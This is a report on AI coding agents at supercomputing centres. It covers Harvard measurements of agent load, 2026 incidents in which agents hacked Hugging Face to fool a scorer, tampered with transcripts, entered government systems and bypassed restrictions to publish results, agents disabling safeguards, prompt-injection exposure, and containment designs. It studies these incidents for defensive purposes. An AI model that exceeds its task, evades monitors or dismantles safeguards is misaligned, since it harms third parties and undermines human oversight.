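Repeating a calculation with another program or method catches faults that are specific to one of them. In the polariton study, FermiLink's agent calculated a state's decay rate and compared it with the width of the matching line in the spectrum, which should follow the same trend. The trends differed, so the agent rejected its first calculation and changed how it fitted the data. Codex without FermiLink accepted the wrong values. The agent had a sound physical reason for the change, but because it had used the line width to choose a method, agreement between the decay rate and the line width was weaker evidence that the method was right.

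Two calculations can also share a mistake, such as a poor interatomic potential. Argonne's comparison of its agents with an expert could not have exposed a mistake of this kind. A comparison also reveals a fault only if it includes a case where the fault changes the output. The faulty and repaired versions of r.avaflow gave identical output on one test case, although the fault changed the results of a longer production run.

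#### Provenance records

A provenance record is the best protection against copied figures like those in the FermiLink test, because it makes figures that no job produced easy to spot. It also makes the other checks possible, since nobody can recompute a result without knowing which output it came from.

A complete record can still describe the wrong computation. In the QuTiP example, the record would list the doubled function among the inputs, and a reviewer would have to know the correct definition to notice the error. The record also needs to include abandoned attempts. If an agent tries twenty analyses of the data and reports the one that gives the clearest result, a record of that analysis alone will look sound.

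## What agents do to a shared cluster: the Harvard measurements

An agent can produce a correct result and still slow the machine down for everyone else. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Harvard, where Zheng and colleagues recorded how agents and people used the FASRC cluster between 7 July and 1 August 2026. FASRC is the research computing service of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and two of the paper's authors work there. Its cluster has more than 1,740 compute nodes, 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs. In those 26 days, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs, about three every second.

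The agents were general coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. They issue the same commands as a person and, unlike ChatAtom, have no fixed template for job requests. Most such assistants have a mode that runs commands without asking the user first, according to *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR).

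### How the researchers told agents from people

Agents share their users' accounts, so Zheng and colleagues identified agent activity from the processes, or running programs, on the login nodes. They traced each process back through the chain of processes that had started it. A process counted as agent-driven if the chain led to a known agent harness, and as human-driven if it led to an interactive terminal with no agent in between. They excluded all other processes. The same job therefore counted as human-driven if the user typed the command to submit it, and as agent-driven if Claude Code submitted it at the user's request.

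This method misses agents that run outside the login nodes. The Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence at Harvard, tells users in its guide *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* to start agents on compute nodes. Users can also run an agent on a laptop and let it send jobs to the cluster, which is one of two arrangements recommended in *Using coding agents on Alps*, from the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS). If many Harvard users do either, the study undercounts agents. However, FASRC only asks users to limit the number of agents on login nodes, so many probably do run there.

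Some agent work would also have been counted as human, such as an unfamiliar harness started from a terminal or a script that an agent wrote and a person launched. The monitor read the list of processes five times a second, so it could miss very short commands. It may well have missed more of the agents' commands, because agents run many more quick file commands than people do, though Zheng and colleagues do not expect the missed commands to bias the comparison.

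### A fifth of the users and over half of the jobs

The minority of users who ran agents submitted most of the jobs. The last column below compares the average user with an agent to the average user without one.

| Measure | Users running agents | Other users | Ratio per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users observed | 19.5% | 80.5% | |
| Jobs | 55.8% | 44.2% | 5.2 |
| CPU core-hours | 29.1% | 70.9% | 1.7 |
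| GPU-hours | 42.7% | 57.3% | 3.1 |

Each ratio comes from dividing a group's share of the work by its share of the users. For jobs, that gives

(55.8 ÷ 19.5) / (44.2 ÷ 80.5) ≈ 5.2.

Users with agents submitted about five times as many jobs per person as other users but used only 1.7 times as many core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core used for one hour). Their average job therefore used about a third as much processor time.

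The ratios are correct only if all four shares have the same base, which is not entirely clear from the paper. The shares refer to the users "observed", who may be fewer than the 1,611 on the cluster. The job count is a bigger problem, because one command can submit an array of 1,000 similar jobs, which can be counted as one submission or as 1,000 jobs. Zheng and colleagues define "job submissions" and "submitted jobs" differently, but give 55.8 per cent as the share of the first in one place and of the second in another. The ratio of 5.2 is therefore less certain than the other two.

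A few very heavy users could also account for much of the difference, since the paper does not show how the jobs were spread among users. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who use agents differ from people who don't. Researchers who train AI models, for instance, were probably quick to adopt coding agents, but they would have used more GPU-hours than most people anyway. Measuring the same users before and after they adopted an agent would show how much of the gap the agents caused, but the study covers less than four weeks and makes no such comparison.

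### How many jobs the agents submitted themselves

The shares in the table cover everything these users did, including work done without an agent. If a researcher uses Claude Code to edit a manuscript and submits 10,000 jobs by hand, all 10,000 count towards the 55.8 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues do not state what share of jobs came from the agents themselves, but some of their other figures allow a rough estimate. The cluster has a test partition, a group of nodes for trial runs with its own queue. It received 1.07 per cent of agent-submitted jobs and 0.29 per cent of human-submitted ones. The agents' rate was 2.285 times the rate for the whole cluster, which must therefore have been about 0.47 per cent. If agents submitted a share x of the jobs, then

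1.07x + 0.29(1 − x) = 0.47, so x ≈ 0.23.

On this estimate, agents submitted about 23 per cent of the jobs, less than half of what the headline figure suggests. The estimate could be very inaccurate if the rate for the whole cluster included jobs that the researchers could not attribute to either an agent or a person. Even when an agent submitted a job, the user may have specified every setting.

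Using a large share of the machine can be fair, because some research needs more computing than other research. Many schedulers also lower the priority of recent heavy users, but they usually apply this to a whole research group, so a student may wait longer because a colleague runs an agent day and night. This adjustment also does not account for the load that agents create outside their jobs. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether other users' waiting times grew.

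### Faster cycles and more cancelled jobs

For agents and people individually, the researchers measured the following.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to revise and resubmit a job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs that finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Scheduler queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
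| File commands per 100 job submissions | 432.7 | 15.4 |

Agents issued a command about every 17 seconds, compared with every six minutes for people. But they completed a full cycle of submitting a job, inspecting it, editing something and resubmitting only 1.9 times as fast, probably because both agents and people have to wait for the queue and for the job to run. The agents' advantage was largest in short cycles. They completed 37.5 per cent of their cycles within ten minutes, compared with 24.7 per cent for people. Within three hours, the figures were 91.3 and 88.8 per cent. Issuing commands faster therefore makes little difference for long simulations, although agents also keep working through nights and weekends.

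Agents cancelled jobs at a higher rate, but some of these cancellations were useful. Agents often submitted a job to test a script, read the early output, cancelled the job and sent a corrected version. Stopping a faulty job early saves computing time, so people might do well to cancel more often. The paper does not report how much computing time cancelled jobs used, so it is unclear whether agents wasted more than people did.

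Very short jobs put a load on the scheduler that the usual accounts don't record. The scheduler has to find a place for each job, start it, clean up and update its database, which takes about as much work for a ten-second job as for a ten-hour one. When one user submits thousands of ten-second jobs, everyone's requests take longer to process. About 56 per cent of the agents' jobs and 54 per cent of people's finished within five minutes, but the agents added a large number that lasted less than a minute, presumably a mixture of quick tests and crashes.

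### The problem with giving trial jobs priority

A user can't sensibly start a large computation until the trial run has finished, so a long wait for a two-minute test can hold up a whole study. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose that schedulers give trial jobs faster service. But any job can be labelled a trial. If five-minute jobs started almost at once, an agent could cut a 12-hour computation into 144 five-minute pieces, saving its progress at the end of each one. It would overtake other users 144 times, and the scheduler would have to manage 144 jobs instead of one.

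To prevent this, the scheduler would have to identify real trials, limit their size and number, and withdraw priority from jobs that turn out not to be trials. Frontier's debug service solves part of the problem by allowing each user only one job at a time. But an agent could still submit its pieces one after another, and the limit hinders honest users who want to test five settings side by side. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the limits belong in the agent, the harness or the scheduler. Users at Harvard choose their own harnesses, so only a limit in the scheduler would apply to all of them.

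There is some evidence that agents already look for faster queues. They sent jobs to the test partition at 3.7 times the rate people did, and the researchers saw some agents misuse the partition by running full computations there. But the higher rate alone doesn't show abuse, because the partition is for testing and agents do a lot of it.

Only 21 per cent of GPU jobs on the cluster made heavy use of both the GPU's processing power and its memory, and 44 per cent used little of either. This means longer waits for others who need a scarce GPU. The figures include people's jobs, so the problem is not specific to agents. To match jobs to suitable hardware, Zheng and colleagues also suggest that centres publish detailed descriptions of their hardware and that agents describe each job's needs in equal detail. Agents might even help reduce the problem, because they can fill in a long form that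 most researchers would skip.

### Repeated queries to the scheduler

Agents made 1.7 times as many scheduler queries per job as people, and up to 14 times as many among users with large numbers of jobs. Many agents wait for a job by running a loop that repeatedly checks its status. The median agent job lasts 193 seconds, so a loop that checks once a second would make 193 queries, when one message at the end would have been enough.

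This load grows faster than the number of jobs. If agents double the number of jobs and also double the queries for each one, the scheduler receives four times as many queries. Queries are free, so the user has no financial reason to stop. The slower scheduler delays everyone who submits a job or checks the queue.

Zheng and colleagues would like the cluster to notify an agent when its job finishes or fails, as *Diamond Agent* (2026) does. They point out that such a message might not reveal problems that leave the job's status unchanged, such as a simulation that is still running but producing nonsense. Anyone who writes a harness can use a simpler remedy. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent that trained AI models on a shared cluster ended its turn after each submission, so it used no tokens while the job waited or ran, which also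 saves the user money.

### Small file operations

Per 100 job submissions, agents ran the command that shows the beginning of a file 176 times, compared with 4.4 times for people. For all commands that read or edit files, the ratio was 28 to 1. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so an agent reads a long file in slices, using a new command for each. A person usually opens the file in an editor and may scroll through all of it in one session, which counts as one command. The counts therefore somewhat exaggerate the difference in what agents and people did, but many small requests do create more work for the file system.

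The machines' storage is suited to thousands of processors reading or writing large blocks of data in order. It keeps metadata, meaning file names, sizes and permissions, on separate servers that all users share. Agents searched the contents of folders 6.7 times as often as people did and listed whole folder trees 7.9 times as often. Searching a folder of a million files sends the metadata servers at least a million requests, even if it finds only one line of text. NSF NCAR warns that such a search slows the file system for everyone. The agent's user might lose a minute, and a colleague whose simulation is saving its results also loses time without knowing why.

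One proposal is to keep the files an agent is using on a drive inside its own node, where small reads are fast. The system then has to keep the local and shared copies consistent when the agent edits them. Another proposal is to run searches on the storage servers and return only the matching lines. That works for a fixed list of operations, but agents combine commands in ways that no list would cover, and letting them run any program on the storage servers would create new risks.

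Centres could also limit how fast each user may request metadata. This is hard because each command is a new process and one user may run several agents. A limit low enough to stop a runaway search could also slow a legitimate job with thousands of processes. The system would also need to tell the agent clearly to wait, because an agent that treats the delay as a fault may try again and add to the load.

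### Lessons that agents lose

Agents repeated one common mistake less often than people did. When a job failed because it ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people. Avoiding these pointless repeat jobs leaves more of the cluster free for other users.

Agents often lose what they learned from a failure when the session ends. Among users whose agents had failures, 57 per cent had at least one recur in the same way on a separate occasion, typically about nine hours later. Zheng and colleagues give no matching figure for people, who also forget things, so this doesn't show that agents are worse. It does suggest that a written record of past failures would save computing time. The researchers propose a shared memory that agents could consult, first for one user and perhaps later for a laboratory or the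 whole cluster. A note that two software versions are incompatible could help hundreds of people, but it might also reveal an unpublished idea or a password, and it might be wrong after a software update.

Agents can also lose track of their progress during a task. Their processes on the login nodes had a median age of 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 days for people's. Maintenance or a crash will interrupt some of them, and an agent that restarts from the beginning may resubmit jobs. The researchers suggest managing agents like jobs, so that the cluster can pause, move and resume them. However, some of the old processes may be left over from sessions that users have closed. ExCL (2026), a computing test laboratory at Oak Ridge, warns users that Claude tends to start helper agents and long-running jobs that can continue after the user closes the program. On a login node, these would take up memory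 that other people need.

### Weakened safeguards

When an agent met an obstacle such as a permission error or a failed security check, it sometimes removed the safeguard without fixing the underlying problem. Zheng and colleagues saw agents open files to every user on the cluster, turn off the checks that confirm a website's identity, retry commands with administrator rights and loosen the restrictions on their own software. Some broke the centre's rules in other ways, by computing on login nodes or by changing files' dates so that the automatic clean-up would not delete them. One server was left open to the public internet without a password. The paper does not give counts for most of these actions or compare them with people's behaviour, so it does not establish how common they are.

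In the Harvard measurements, agents issued one forced-delete command 5.6 times as often per user as people did. Most of these deletions were probably harmless, since an agent that creates many temporary files has to remove them. More worryingly, a command meant to delete everything in a named folder was missing the folder's name in 3.5 per cent of its uses, so it pointed at the top of the file system. File permissions would normally protect other people's private data, but not a project folder that the whole group can change.

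Outside material adds a further risk. Of the users with agents, 77.2 per cent had an agent fetch something from outside the cluster, most often program code. An attacker could therefore hide a prompt injection in an installation guide or a code comment, which an agent reads as part of its ordinary work. Web searches were less common, at 15.6 per cent. These figures measure exposure, and the researchers do not report a successful attack. They also found 127 exposed API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access a service. An agent that includes a key in a command can make it visible to other users of the same login node, and the key's owner pays for any misuse.

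Zheng and colleagues want the operating system to enforce the most important limits, because agents tend to work around restrictions. A filter that rejects dangerous commands helps, but an agent can write a script that does the same thing as a rejected command. A limit on which files the agent's process may change applies however the agent tries to change them. They also propose that the system track where each piece of text came from, so that a sentence in a downloaded file could never authorise a change of permissions. They present all their proposals as open research problems and have not tested any of them.

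*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* provides a small example of why enforcement matters. The agent's instructions prohibited training models on login nodes, but it did so once anyway. The researchers then added a script that rejected any training command outside a scheduled job. One violation is little evidence about how often agents ignore instructions, but the script took little effort to add.

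### Evidence from national machines

We found no national centre that has published comparable shares of jobs or computing time. The nearest evidence is from Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol with about 3,800 users. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) lists problems that Isambard-AI's operators had seen. Several processes had queried the scheduler for the queue at the same time, each ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Searches across the entire file system had overloaded the metadata server. Some agents also repaired themselves, so tasks that staff killed came back instantly, which made problems harder to diagnose.

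Gilham and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened, and they do not separate agents' activity from people's. In their most dramatic case, one user accumulated about a billion files, and the file system reached its limit on the number of files. They attribute this to gaps in the user's knowledge, the tools and the centre's safeguards, and do not say whether an agent created the files. A draft of the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, also mentions past accidents in which frequent queries disrupted the scheduler, but does not attribute them to agents.

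People caused such problems well before agents did. Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva sampled activity on Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer, throughout 2020 and 2021 (*Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*). They found users who gamed its policies, slowed down file access or did all their computing on the login nodes. Agents can do the same things faster and at any hour.

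The Harvard shares probably do not apply to a machine like Frontier. The average job at Harvard used only about five core-hours, whereas OLCF gives priority to jobs that need thousands of nodes. A machine with many small projects, such as Isambard-AI, is more likely to resemble Harvard. But status queries and file searches do not wait in the queue, so an agent could overload the scheduler or the metadata servers of any centre that lets it use a login node, even if its project had no computing time left.

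## Agents that went beyond their assigned task in 2026

Some agents on the Harvard cluster removed safeguards that blocked them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed more serious cases, in which agents entered other organisations' computers or published work without permission. The agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, but by means that the tasks did not allow. Most of the cases come from the companies' own tests and training, but they are the best evidence so far on whether capable agents stay within a task when they can work on it for days.

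### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test, called ExploitGym, involved tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

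Some of the agents found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

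Accounts differ on why the agents carried out the attack. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's analysis, reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The second account is better supported, because the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning in over a thousand transcripts. The attack gained the agents nothing. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but the version OpenAI was using did not.

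Impossible tasks played a large part in agents going beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

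The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those in the test, but most of the others probably never saw the messages, so this is weak evidence of restraint. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part.

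The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not check OpenAI's own report. They found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated misrecorded some of the agent's actions because agents had tampered with the transcripts. The changes were small, but they show that a provenance record is less reliable if the agent can alter it.

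### Warnings before the attack

The first signs came two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 12 May, an agent could not access a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to add their own. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

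On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared service that supplied them with software. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its security tests on 7 July, three days before agents began using stolen or exposed credentials against Hugging Face.

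Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

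OpenAI identified its own agents 23 days after the June alert. The alert had led staff to the right test, so better detection alone would not have prevented the attack. Someone would also have had to understand what the activity meant and be willing to stop the run.

### Agents doing ordinary research

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. It also accessed three other government systems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* The Medicare portal holds totals rather than individual claims, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records.

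OpenAI learned of the case in August, as CNN reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. The prime minister discussed the case publicly two weeks later.

A day before the Medicare case, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, matched the requests to a public benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying in four states. The agents also made a crude hacking attempt, which failed. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained anything but public data, and the department reported no effect on its services.

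The researchers linked many of the requests to OpenAI and told the department about the hacking attempt 100 days after it happened. The 200,000 requests show that a simple factual question can put a heavy load on somebody else's machine. Several agents may have been working on the same question, so the total can't be used to work out how much traffic a single agent creates.

CNN quoted OpenAI as saying that most of the activity it had reviewed involved "routine research tasks". By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure was reported without the total number of agents or tasks, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often such incidents occur.

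### A result published against instructions

In another case, OpenAI was internally testing a model built to work alone for very long periods. It asked the model to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model did the research well, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead and published the results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it, a point at which earlier models had given up.

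OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used its method. Cancelling a job does not let a centre take back a result that has already been published. For a research group with a patent application or a partner's confidential data, publication could be the most harmful part of the mistake.

The case resembles a prompt injection without an attacker. The benchmark contained an instruction written in good faith for human participants, and the model gave it more weight than its user's instruction. Scientific software contains many similar instructions, such as requests to report results to a shared database.

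OpenAI suspended access to the model after this and other incidents, then restored it for limited use with a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without good reason. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. Staff at a national supercomputer would probably judge the same attempt more severely, because the other machines might hold a different university's unpublished data.

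### Tests at other companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake, and the model went on to change another company's internal systems.

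The internet connection explains how the agents reached real computers, but not fully why they broke into them. The agents may have believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. If so, they misjudged where the task ended rather than being willing to ignore its limits.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). AISI's count is one of the few published that also give the total number of runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the rate is not an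 estimate of how often commercial agents misbehave.

### What the developers changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in training runs and tests where its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved the monitor knowing about this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of misconduct.

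Despite these changes, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found several. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

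OpenAI said its exercise had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But in October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

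OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its task and authorisation.

A developer could go further and write a safety case before an agent runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. A safety case for ExploitGym would have had to claim that the agents could not reach one another or the internet. The June alert contradicted that claim, so staff would have had a clear reason to stop the run until someone repaired the argument. An argument that an agent is safe on OpenAI's network would not show that it is safe in a different context,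 such as a computing centre's cluster with thousands of users.

On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight without direction from an operator or attacker. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing. Eurasia Review argues that organisations should also report near misses in a common format, including what the agent was assigned to do and which limit it crossed. If supercomputing centres kept such reports, they could compare cases and eventually estimate how often agents cross their limits.

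### Would a science agent do the same?

There are good reasons to doubt that the Hugging Face attack would happen again on a supercomputer. OpenAI had asked those agents to break into software and had let them reason for an unusually long time, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had not run amok but had cheated while doing what it was asked to do.

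Safeguards also make a large difference. In a test that OpenAI created after the attack, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. Even so, a low rate can add up. Suppose that 5 per cent of tasks led to a violation without safeguards, and that safeguards cut this a hundredfold. A centre whose agents carried out 10,000 tasks a month would still have

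10,000 × 0.05 / 100 = 5 violations a month.

A research group that builds its own harness might not get the full reduction, because its harness would replace ChatGPT's. For example, the Argonne agents that screened materials on Aurora used an open-weight model on the laboratory's own service, where OpenAI's monitors do not run. Their narrow tools provided a different protection by preventing the agents from writing commands for the scheduler. The general coding assistants on the Harvard cluster could write these commands.

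Evidence since July suggests that agents also behave this way outside security tests. The agents looking for a protein file, healthcare figures and school statistics had ordinary research tasks. Like many of the ExploitGym agents, they had met an obstacle they could not get past by permitted means. Researchers on supercomputers often meet such obstacles, including a missing dataset, a colleague's locked folder or an allocation that has run out. However, OpenAI's review covers training and testing, so these cases do not show how often a finished product would do the same.

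A violation could be more serious on a supercomputer. An agent there may have thousands of processors to keep trying with, and its user's account may give it access to a project folder that holds other people's work. Agents that belong to different members of a project could also leave each other messages in that folder, much as OpenAI's agents did in the service they shared. A supercomputing centre is otherwise better protected than OpenAI's test was, because each user has a named account, file permissions separate projects, and the scheduler limits and records every job. Credentials that cover only one task would further limit what an agent can access.

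Two news searches found no report of an agent going beyond its task in this way on a national supercomputer, and Cable and colleagues do not list a supercomputer among the sites that agents targeted. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Australian government and the US Department of Education both learned of their incidents from outsiders months later, and a computing centre that cannot tell agents from people would struggle to recognise an incident.

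A direct test would be more informative than further argument. Researchers could give agents ordinary simulation tasks on an isolated copy of a cluster, using the same harnesses scientists use, and make some tasks impossible by removing a file or setting the allocation too low. They could then compare the share of agents that stop and report the problem with the share that open a colleague's folder or charge the job to another project.

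## Restricted access for agents at Fugaku and Oak Ridge

Supercomputing centres control access by account, but an account usually permits much more than a single task needs. In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Jie Li (2026) gives the example of a user who belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one of them. If the agent reads the other project's files or submits an unrelated job, the operating system and the scheduler record only permitted activity by that user, even though nobody asked for either action.

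Li's main concern is prompt injection, but the incidents at OpenAI show that agents can also stray from their task without an attacker. On a supercomputer, the login would be genuine in either case, and the commands could pass all the centre's checks. File permissions and quotas limit what the account can do, but they aren't based on what the user asked for. Li therefore argues that agents need "task-scoped authority", meaning access only to what the current task requires. Li's position paper reports no measurements, but Li is developing a benchmark, TaskBound, to test how often hostile text diverts agents and whether defences still let them finish their work.

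LARA-HPC, which its developers configured for Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, restricts the jobs an agent can put together. Oak Ridge's Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M) limits an agent's access by giving it a credential that works for only one project.

### How LARA-HPC prepares a job

In *LARA-HPC*, Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) describe a system for density functional theory calculations with a program called BigDFT. They argue that agents can't work by trial and error on a supercomputer, as they often do on a laptop, because every failed attempt wastes computing time and means another wait in the queue. They consider even a 95 per cent success rate too low. The system therefore checks each calculation as far as it can before submitting it.

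The agent runs on the user's own computer and has no command line on Fugaku, so it cannot send its own commands to the scheduler or browse the machine's files. A Python package called remotemanager handles all contact with the supercomputer, using a job template written by a person. The published template for Fugaku sets a two-hour time limit, names the queue and the project to charge, and loads the software. The agent can change only three values in the template: the number of nodes, the number of parallel processes per node and the number of threads per process.

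In the simplest arrangement, a person also writes the calculation and offers it to the agent as a tool. One such tool computes the energy of a water molecule and lets the agent choose only the computing resources, the spacing of the numerical grid and whether to do a dry run. This is safe but rigid, because each variation on the calculation would need a new tool or a more complicated one. For example, a chemist who wants the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms may have to compare several approximations, or refine a setting until the answer stops changing.

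LARA-HPC therefore lets the agent write new scientific code but keeps that code inside the fixed job template. A large language model first works out which calculation the request needs. A smaller model then handles narrower steps such as writing the code, guided by examples from a BigDFT training course. Software checks the syntax and whether the code uses BigDFT's functions correctly.

The last check is the dry run. BigDFT reads the input, sets up the calculation and estimates how much memory it would need, without running the computationally intensive part. If any check fails, the error message goes back to the model, which corrects the code and tries again. Once the code passes, remotemanager fills in the template, copies the files to Fugaku and submits the job. It later retrieves the results and any error messages, so a person can see what ran and, if it failed, why.

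Dawson and colleagues also designed a review stage, in which another agent would judge whether the calculation suits the question, but they had not fully built it. They do not describe any step where a person must approve a job before it runs.

### What the dry run caught and what it may have missed

In the main demonstration, a user asked how strongly a water molecule binds to a titanium dioxide surface. This takes three calculations: one for the surface with the water (291 atoms), one for the bare surface (288 atoms) and one for the water alone. A dry run showed that the largest would need about 197 gigabytes of memory if it ran as a single process.

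The user then told the agent to plan for Fugaku, with four processes per node and 26 gigabytes of usable memory on each node. Each process could therefore use

26 × 1,024 / 4 = 6,656 megabytes.

The agent did two more dry runs. With 8 nodes, each process would need 6,935 megabytes, which is too much. With 10 nodes, each would need 5,473, so the agent recommended 10. Nine nodes would probably have been enough, at roughly 6,100 megabytes per process, but with less to spare. Without the dry runs, the user might have waited in the queue for an eight-node job that then ran out of memory.

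The dry run also caught physics mistakes. One script gave a single hydrogen atom a magnetic polarisation of two, which is impossible for an atom with one electron. BigDFT's error message explained the problem, and the agent corrected the value. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that this worked only because BigDFT's developers had built in that check and a clear message. Other simulation programs would need good dry runs too.

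One of the reported corrections may be wrong. A user asked for the centre of mass of a water molecule, and the agent called a BigDFT function that does not exist. After the dry run failed, the agent switched to a function called "centroid" and the script ran. A centroid normally gives every atom equal weight, whereas a centre of mass weights atoms by mass and so lies closer to the oxygen atom. For the water molecule in the paper's sample code, the centroid is about 0.50 ångströms from the oxygen atom and the centre of mass about 0.08. If BigDFT uses the word in its usual sense, the agent returned the wrong point and no check detected the error.

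These are all selected examples, and Dawson and colleagues do not report how many requests they tried or how often the agent succeeded. The titanium dioxide demonstration ends with the recommended number of nodes, without the binding energy the user wanted. It is therefore good evidence that a dry run can prevent some failed jobs, but not that LARA-HPC can reliably complete a study on Fugaku.

### Scoped tokens at Oak Ridge

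*Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues, 2025) describes S3M, a gateway that lets outside programs use OLCF's computers. S3M is designed for laboratory instruments and AI agents that need to start computations without a person logging in each time. Every request for a protected service must carry a scoped token, a credential that permits only certain actions for one project and a limited time.

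A person has to create the token by logging in to OLCF's website, selecting a project, and choosing the token's permissions and expiry date. One permission covers submitting and cancelling jobs, and has a read-only version. Another covers temporary messaging services, which let programs exchange data while a job runs. A token can also be limited to a single use or set to start working at a later date, according to OLCF's *Tokens*. The user can revoke it at any time.

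A job submitted with a token runs under a separate account that belongs to the project, according to OLCF's *Get a Token*. In Li's example, the agent should then be unable to read the second project's files, even though its user can. The separate account also lets the centre's staff distinguish these jobs from ones that people submit by hand. At CSC, Finland's national computing centre, by contrast, requests made with a token run under the user's own account.

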